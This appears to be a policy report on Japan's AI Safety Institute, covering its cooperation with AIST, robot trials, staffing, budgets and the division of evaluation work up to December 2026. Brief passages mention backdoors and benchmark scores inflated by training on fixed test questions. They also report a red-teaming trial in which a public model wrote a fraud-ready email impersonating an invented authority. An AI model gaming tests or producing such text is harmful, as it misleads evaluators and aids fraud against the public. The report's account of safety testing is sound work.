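The trials take place in the Business Demonstration Working Group, which J-AISI set up under its Steering Committee in March 2025. The group has sub-groups for healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking that a product or organisation meets a standard). Their members develop scenarios, datasets and guides for their own fields, and J-AISI can use what they learn in its general guides.

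J-AISI was already supposed to draw on AIST's research in 2025. Under an earlier METI plan, also published by the Cabinet Office, J-AISI would inform several ministries' AI projects about developments abroad and use their findings to prepare revisions of its guides. The NEDO project was one of them. The 2026 plan makes AIST's side more specific, with the following targets for March 2027:

| Research theme | What AIST has to deliver |
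|---|---|
| General evaluation and management technology | Three reports to J-AISI on multimodal AI and physical AI (AI that acts through machines such as robots) |
| Evaluation methods for particular industries | Trials on four AI products or services, two in daily-living support and two in collaborative robots, and a report to J-AISI |
| Standards and guidance | A guideline with criteria for AI agents, and an explanation for companies of how to make multimodal AI safe |

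Collaborative robots work alongside people instead of behind a fence. Including them is the main change from the NEDO project, whose five planned trials all concerned daily life. AIST also has to contribute to ISO/IEC standards, support its company consortium and give J-AISI the results of its standards work.

The targets count reports, trials and guidelines, so they are easy to check but are a weak measure of quality. AIST could meet them even if a trial showed that an evaluation method did not work, though that finding would still be useful to J-AISI if AIST reported it. The timing of the agent guideline is more awkward, because J-AISI issued its own guidance on agents in July 2026. Unless AIST finished early, its criteria would have to wait for a later version of that guidance.

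J-AISI had its own target of publishing one sub-group guide in the first half of the fiscal year. Its publications list shows a healthcare guide on 2 April 2026 and the robotics guide on 23 July, and either would meet the target. None of AIST's reports appears on the list up to 23 July, but they were not yet due, and METI only requires AIST to give them to J-AISI, not to publish them.

The funding route is also new. For the NEDO project, the Cabinet Office transferred funds to METI, METI gave them to NEDO as an operating grant, and NEDO commissioned the research. Under the January 2026 plan, METI gives an operating grant directly to AIST, without going through NEDO, and AIST can then commission universities and companies or do joint research with them. IPA receives a separate grant for J-AISI's part.

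Under the Cabinet Office's April 2026 plan for strengthening J-AISI, however, AIST would receive the money by commission. METI's document shows what the ministry intended in January, not what was paid, so the actual route remains uncertain. The route matters because a body that commissions research can set its terms in a contract, whereas a direct grant leaves AIST answerable to METI.

### From a delivery robot to a J-AISI guide

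A test of delivery robots shows how AIST's work can reach a J-AISI guide. It was part of the robotics sub-group's work in fiscal 2025, so it does not count towards the 2027 targets. *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み* (中坊, 2026), by AIST researcher Yoshihiro Nakabo, describes the procedure.

Since 2023, Japanese law has allowed small remote-controlled vehicles on pavements. They may drive themselves if an operator can take over at any time, and one person has supervised as many as four at once. AIST and Panasonic Holdings each supplied a robot for a test around a railway station in Tokyo, indoors and in a partly open area that stood in for a public road.

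The sub-group had six questions. Three concerned the robot:

- Can people nearby predict what it will do next?
- Does it misread a situation and choose a move that seems logical but is unsafe?
- Does it keep enough distance and time in reserve when it is unsure?

The others concerned the remote operator. The sub-group asked whether alerts came early enough, whether the operator had the information to decide when to step in, and whether people could explain afterwards what had happened.

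The scenes included traffic cones, a blind corner and a person walking slowly ahead of the robot, which tests whether the robot gradually gets too close without anyone noticing. AIST's robot steered around the cones by itself, while Panasonic's stopped and alerted the operator, who steered it past. Nakabo reports no notable difference between the two and nothing that felt unnatural. This is a modest result from a simple obstacle, and an operator watching four robots might find it harder if several stopped at once.

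Nakabo lists four evaluation perspectives for this test: recognition and judgement, behaviour, explainability and human involvement. All four are in J-AISI's robotics guide.

The café test, in which a robot carried drinks to a meeting room, shows more clearly how a trial can improve the guidance. Evaluators watched the robot and recorded the risks they saw, and the sub-group compared their notes with its draft perspectives. It found that the draft did not adequately cover three areas: unusual situations, such as a delivery that interrupts the wrong meeting; changes in the surroundings, which can make a robot's map wrong and cause a collision; and people's reactions, such as being startled and falling. The sub-group then set out to add the missing points.

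For 2026, the sub-group plans to continue the café and pavement work, mainly with J-AISI funding, and to update the guide with a manual on evaluation methods and a report on the trials. It is also considering a trial of industrial collaborative robots. AIST has to complete two trials in that field by March 2027.

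## How the 2026 reform plans divide the work

AIST's robot research is part of a wider plan to turn J-AISI into an institute that can test AI systems itself. The Cabinet Office outlined the plan in a draft paper of 7 April 2026. According to the office, J-AISI did not have the research staff or equipment to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, while its foreign counterparts had their own test environments and computing power and examined the most advanced AI models before release. J-AISI also did no work on hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or AI systems that steer people's opinions.

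In the same assessment, the office complains that J-AISI only used the results of AIST and the other national institutes instead of becoming their command centre, and that it ended up producing nothing but guides for companies. This is a little harsh, since the office also credits J-AISI in the same paper with leading work on joint testing in the international network of AI safety institutes, which in July 2025 published reports on two joint exercises. Still, taking part in occasional international exercises is much less than being able to test a new model whenever one appears.

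### Too few people or too many layers

The Cabinet Office blames a shortage of money and staff. It compares J-AISI, which has 31 people and received 380 million yen in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, with a British institute that has more than 200 people and started with £100 million (about 20 billion yen).

J-AISI agrees in its annual report of 31 March 2026 that it is small. It adds that AI specialists are scarce everywhere and that limits on public-sector pay make them harder to hire. But it repeats its earlier complaint that differing information rules and layers of governance slow it down. It points out that Britain put its institute inside a ministry and brought policy and technical decisions together, whereas J-AISI carries out a policy that several ministries have agreed on.

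These explanations imply different remedies. With a larger budget, J-AISI could hire researchers and buy computing power, but it would still answer to the same council of ministries and institutes.

### Sixty, one hundred or two hundred staff

In December 2025, politicians pushed mainly for J-AISI to grow. On 19 December, a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published an urgent proposal for the institute. The subcommittee wanted AI developers around the world to commission J-AISI to test their frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. J-AISI would work with other public agencies and private organisations at first and later build the capability itself, so its reliance on institutes such as AIST for evaluation would be temporary.

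The subcommittee asked the government to raise J-AISI's staff quickly from 30 to 60, with the British institute as the model. It also wanted every ministry to lend people to J-AISI, and J-AISI to be free to pay specialists more than civil servants earn. It proposed that the Cabinet Office become a co-supervisor of J-AISI and share the funding with METI.

On the day of the party's proposal, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had asked the partner organisations for staff as a minister in February 2024, set a target of 200 people, on a par with Britain. She told two ministers to gather them from all ministries, industry and universities. Four days later, the Cabinet adopted the government's first AI Basic Plan, with a more modest promise to roughly double the staff immediately.

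The Cabinet Office's April roadmap provides for 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029, but gives no date for reaching 200.

To reach 60 staff, the office asked ministries to lend J-AISI 13 officials, a number that was still provisional, for one or two years starting between April and July 2026. Five would work on guidelines for particular industries, data quality and certification, three on security, and three on running the organisation. The other two would handle foreign cooperation and a survey of how people use AI. If all 13 came and nobody left, J-AISI would have 44 people, 16 short of the target. It was already hiring, mainly researchers. The Cabinet Office wants to make J-AISI a place where researchers can easily contribute and advance their careers. This could attract people from AIST, but it could also leave AIST with fewer staff.

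J-AISI's funding grew faster than its staff. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided 8.8 billion yen for strengthening J-AISI, about 23 times the 380 million yen of the year before. This comparison overstates the increase in J-AISI's own funding, because the Cabinet Office lists AIST's robot research among the uses of the 8.8 billion yen. It gives no breakdown, so AIST's share is unknown.

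METI published a separate plan in January 2026 for J-AISI's own work under that budget. By March 2027, J-AISI has to produce:

- one guide to developing and using new AI systems such as agents
- one tool for evaluating the particular risks of such systems
- three datasets for training and evaluation
- one program for checking AI systems against the benchmarks
- a scheme for certifying AI systems

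IPA will commission companies to do much of this work, including the surveys, tool building and data preparation. The Cabinet Office, however, wants J-AISI to develop evaluation tools itself. Companies can deliver a tool by the deadline, but J-AISI will learn to build the next one only if its own staff take part in the work.

### Who does what

The April paper gives J-AISI four jobs: creating yardsticks for AI safety, evaluating AI systems itself, collecting and analysing information, and leading international cooperation. The Cabinet Office names partners for some tasks but leaves others open:

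| Task | Who does it | Explicit or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| International standards that originate in Japan | J-AISI together with AIST | Explicit |
| Safety research, guidelines and standards work on collaborative robots | AIST | Explicit |
| An environment in which third parties can evaluate AI | J-AISI with IPA, NICT and other partners | Explicit for IPA and NICT; any role for AIST is inferred |
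| Guides for new kinds of AI and for particular industries | J-AISI | Explicit |
| Benchmarks | J-AISI | Explicit; NII's role is inferred from its work on the existing benchmark project |
| Testing frontier models for harmful misuse | J-AISI | Explicit |
| Evaluating physical AI, including robots | J-AISI | Explicit; AIST's help is inferred from its robot research |
| Coordinating the institutes | J-AISI | Mostly inferred from the criticism that it had failed to do so |

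RIKEN has no task of its own in the paper.

AIST and J-AISI both have roles in AI standards work. AIST says it leads the coordination of Japan's contribution to SC 42, the international committee on AI standards. J-AISI's staff help run the Japanese committee that follows SC 42, and one of them chaired the drafting of Japanese versions of two AI standards in fiscal 2025. The Cabinet Office wants the two institutes to develop standards together but does not say which should lead. Its roadmap begins with discussions in Japan and moves on to international proposals by fiscal 2028. J-AISI is also to consider tests of whether a product meets a standard.

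The two institutes' work overlaps even more on guidance. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to write guides on multimodal AI, agents and physical AI. AIST already has a guideline on multimodal AI and is due to produce one on agents. A sensible division would be for AIST to develop and test the methods and for J-AISI to turn them into general guidance. METI's plan requires AIST to send its reports to J-AISI, which suggests a similar division, but the Cabinet Office does not explain how the two sets of guidelines should fit together.

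J-AISI's most ambitious task is testing for misuse. It would examine new products from companies with which it has a cooperation memorandum, starting with language models and later covering agents and physical AI. The roadmap lists deepfakes, copyright infringement and help with making chemical or biological weapons among the misuses to test for.

These tests depend on access to the models. J-AISI signed a memorandum with the American developer Anthropic on 29 October 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, they will share information about evaluation, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where the technology is heading. The summary does not mention access to models before release, which the office says the American institute has obtained from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without that access, J-AISI could have to wait for a model's public release before testing it, even with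 an excellent test environment.

### How far J-AISI should direct the institutes

Before writing the paper, the Cabinet Office consulted AIST and RIKEN on 5 March 2026, NICT on 9 March and NII on 11 March. It also held two meetings with ministry officials that month and consulted a working group on the AI Basic Plan. The paper lists the main comments from these discussions without naming the speakers, so AIST's own position is unknown.

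Nobody in the list opposes a stronger J-AISI, but the participants disagree about how much it should direct everyone else. The list includes a question about how to strengthen the whole system around J-AISI while preserving the variety of the institutes' research. It also includes a request for a permanent forum where the partners can speak frankly, which suggests that at least one participant found the existing committees inadequate for that.

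The case for central direction starts with the Cabinet Office's argument that Japan has to pool people, knowledge and money from government, industry and universities to lead in making international rules. With research spread over several institutes, each can do good work while an important subject, such as backdoors, gets too little attention. A foreign government or an AI developer also finds it easier to deal with one institute than with five.

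*生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a testing platform that NICT is developing with the AI company Preferred Networks and the cloud provider Sakura Internet. The partners point out that a developer can raise a model's score on a fixed set of test questions by training on them, without making the model safer. NICT's system therefore keeps generating new risky questions and judges the answers automatically. In one trial, it asked a publicly available model for an email in the name of an invented authority, and the model wrote text that could have been used for investment fraud. A second component compares a model's answers with a large collection of web pages to find likely errors.

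J-AISI and NII are addressing the same weakness differently, by keeping the evaluation data for their common benchmark secret. Secret questions make it easy to compare models fairly, but they can leak or become outdated. Fresh questions can follow new kinds of misuse, though their difficulty may vary and the automatic judge can make mistakes. It would be premature for a command centre to choose between the two approaches while NICT's components are prototypes and the benchmark is still under development.

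The Cabinet Office proposes a compromise in which J-AISI would hold regular exchanges with the partners, map the work that they and others are doing in Japan, and consider what is missing. It would also revise the partnership agreement if necessary. Looking for gaps is a much weaker role than directing the institutes, and it leaves their existing research alone.

The office does not say which terms it might change. A revision could make it easier to share confidential test results or set up joint teams. Since AIST must consent to any task J-AISI gives it, control over AIST's research would more likely come through METI or research contracts.

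At the meeting on 7 April, ministries and institutes asked questions about the paper, but the Cabinet Office's minutes do not record what they asked.

### Developments up to December 2026

The Cabinet approved a revised AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026 (MLex, *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty*, 2026). *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) puts J-AISI at the centre of Japan's capacity to evaluate AI models, build technical safeguards and share information in a crisis. It promises more staff with technical expertise but sets no number, although the first plan had promised to double the staff.

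The plan also requires a mechanism for using evaluation results to improve regulations, guidelines and ministries' work. This could give J-AISI more influence than a larger staff would, because a ministry can easily ignore a test result it has no duty to consider.

The chapter on AI governance does not mention AIST. It makes the Cabinet Office the lead ministry for strengthening J-AISI, alongside METI and the communications ministry, which oversees NICT. METI alone is responsible for taking part in international AI standards committees, which fits AIST's role in the April paper. But the government also wants J-AISI to work on international standards, so the revised plan does not settle who leads on standards either.

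In March 2026 J-AISI had six teams, including one for standards. Its slides of July 2026 show three groups instead, for strategy, evaluation research and safety verification. The new names fit the plan to do more testing, but the slides do not show which group took over standards, the subject on which J-AISI is supposed to work with AIST. One of the deputy directors is Satoshi Sekine, apparently the same Sekine who presented the common benchmark project for NII, which would give NII a personal link to J-AISI's leadership.

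Progress on the other proposals is harder to establish:

- **Supervision.** Making the Cabinet Office a co-supervisor requires a change in the law, which the office planned to consider by the end of spring 2026. J-AISI's July slides still name only METI and the Digital Agency as IPA's supervisors. That is weak evidence, because a note on the same slide dates its information to April 2025.
- **Staff.** The latest published figure in these documents is the 31 people of April 2026. Neither the revised Basic Plan nor the July slides give a new one, so it is unclear how close J-AISI has come to 60.
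- **The agreement with AIST.** In July, J-AISI still presented the partnership agreement of August 2024 as the basis for cooperation. The slides do not mention a revision or a separate agreement with AIST.

The budget for fiscal 2027 was also undecided in early December. In August, the Cabinet Office requested 174 billion yen for science, technology and innovation, up from 64 billion, but this category is too broad to show how much J-AISI might receive. The communications ministry made a much more specific request, asking for about 46 billion yen to research and build NICT's testing platform, according to 日本時事新聞. That is more than five times the total the government provided for strengthening J-AISI in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. Ministries often receive less than they request, but even a fraction of that sum would make NICT, a partner institute under a different ministry, one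 of the main centres of AI evaluation in Japan.
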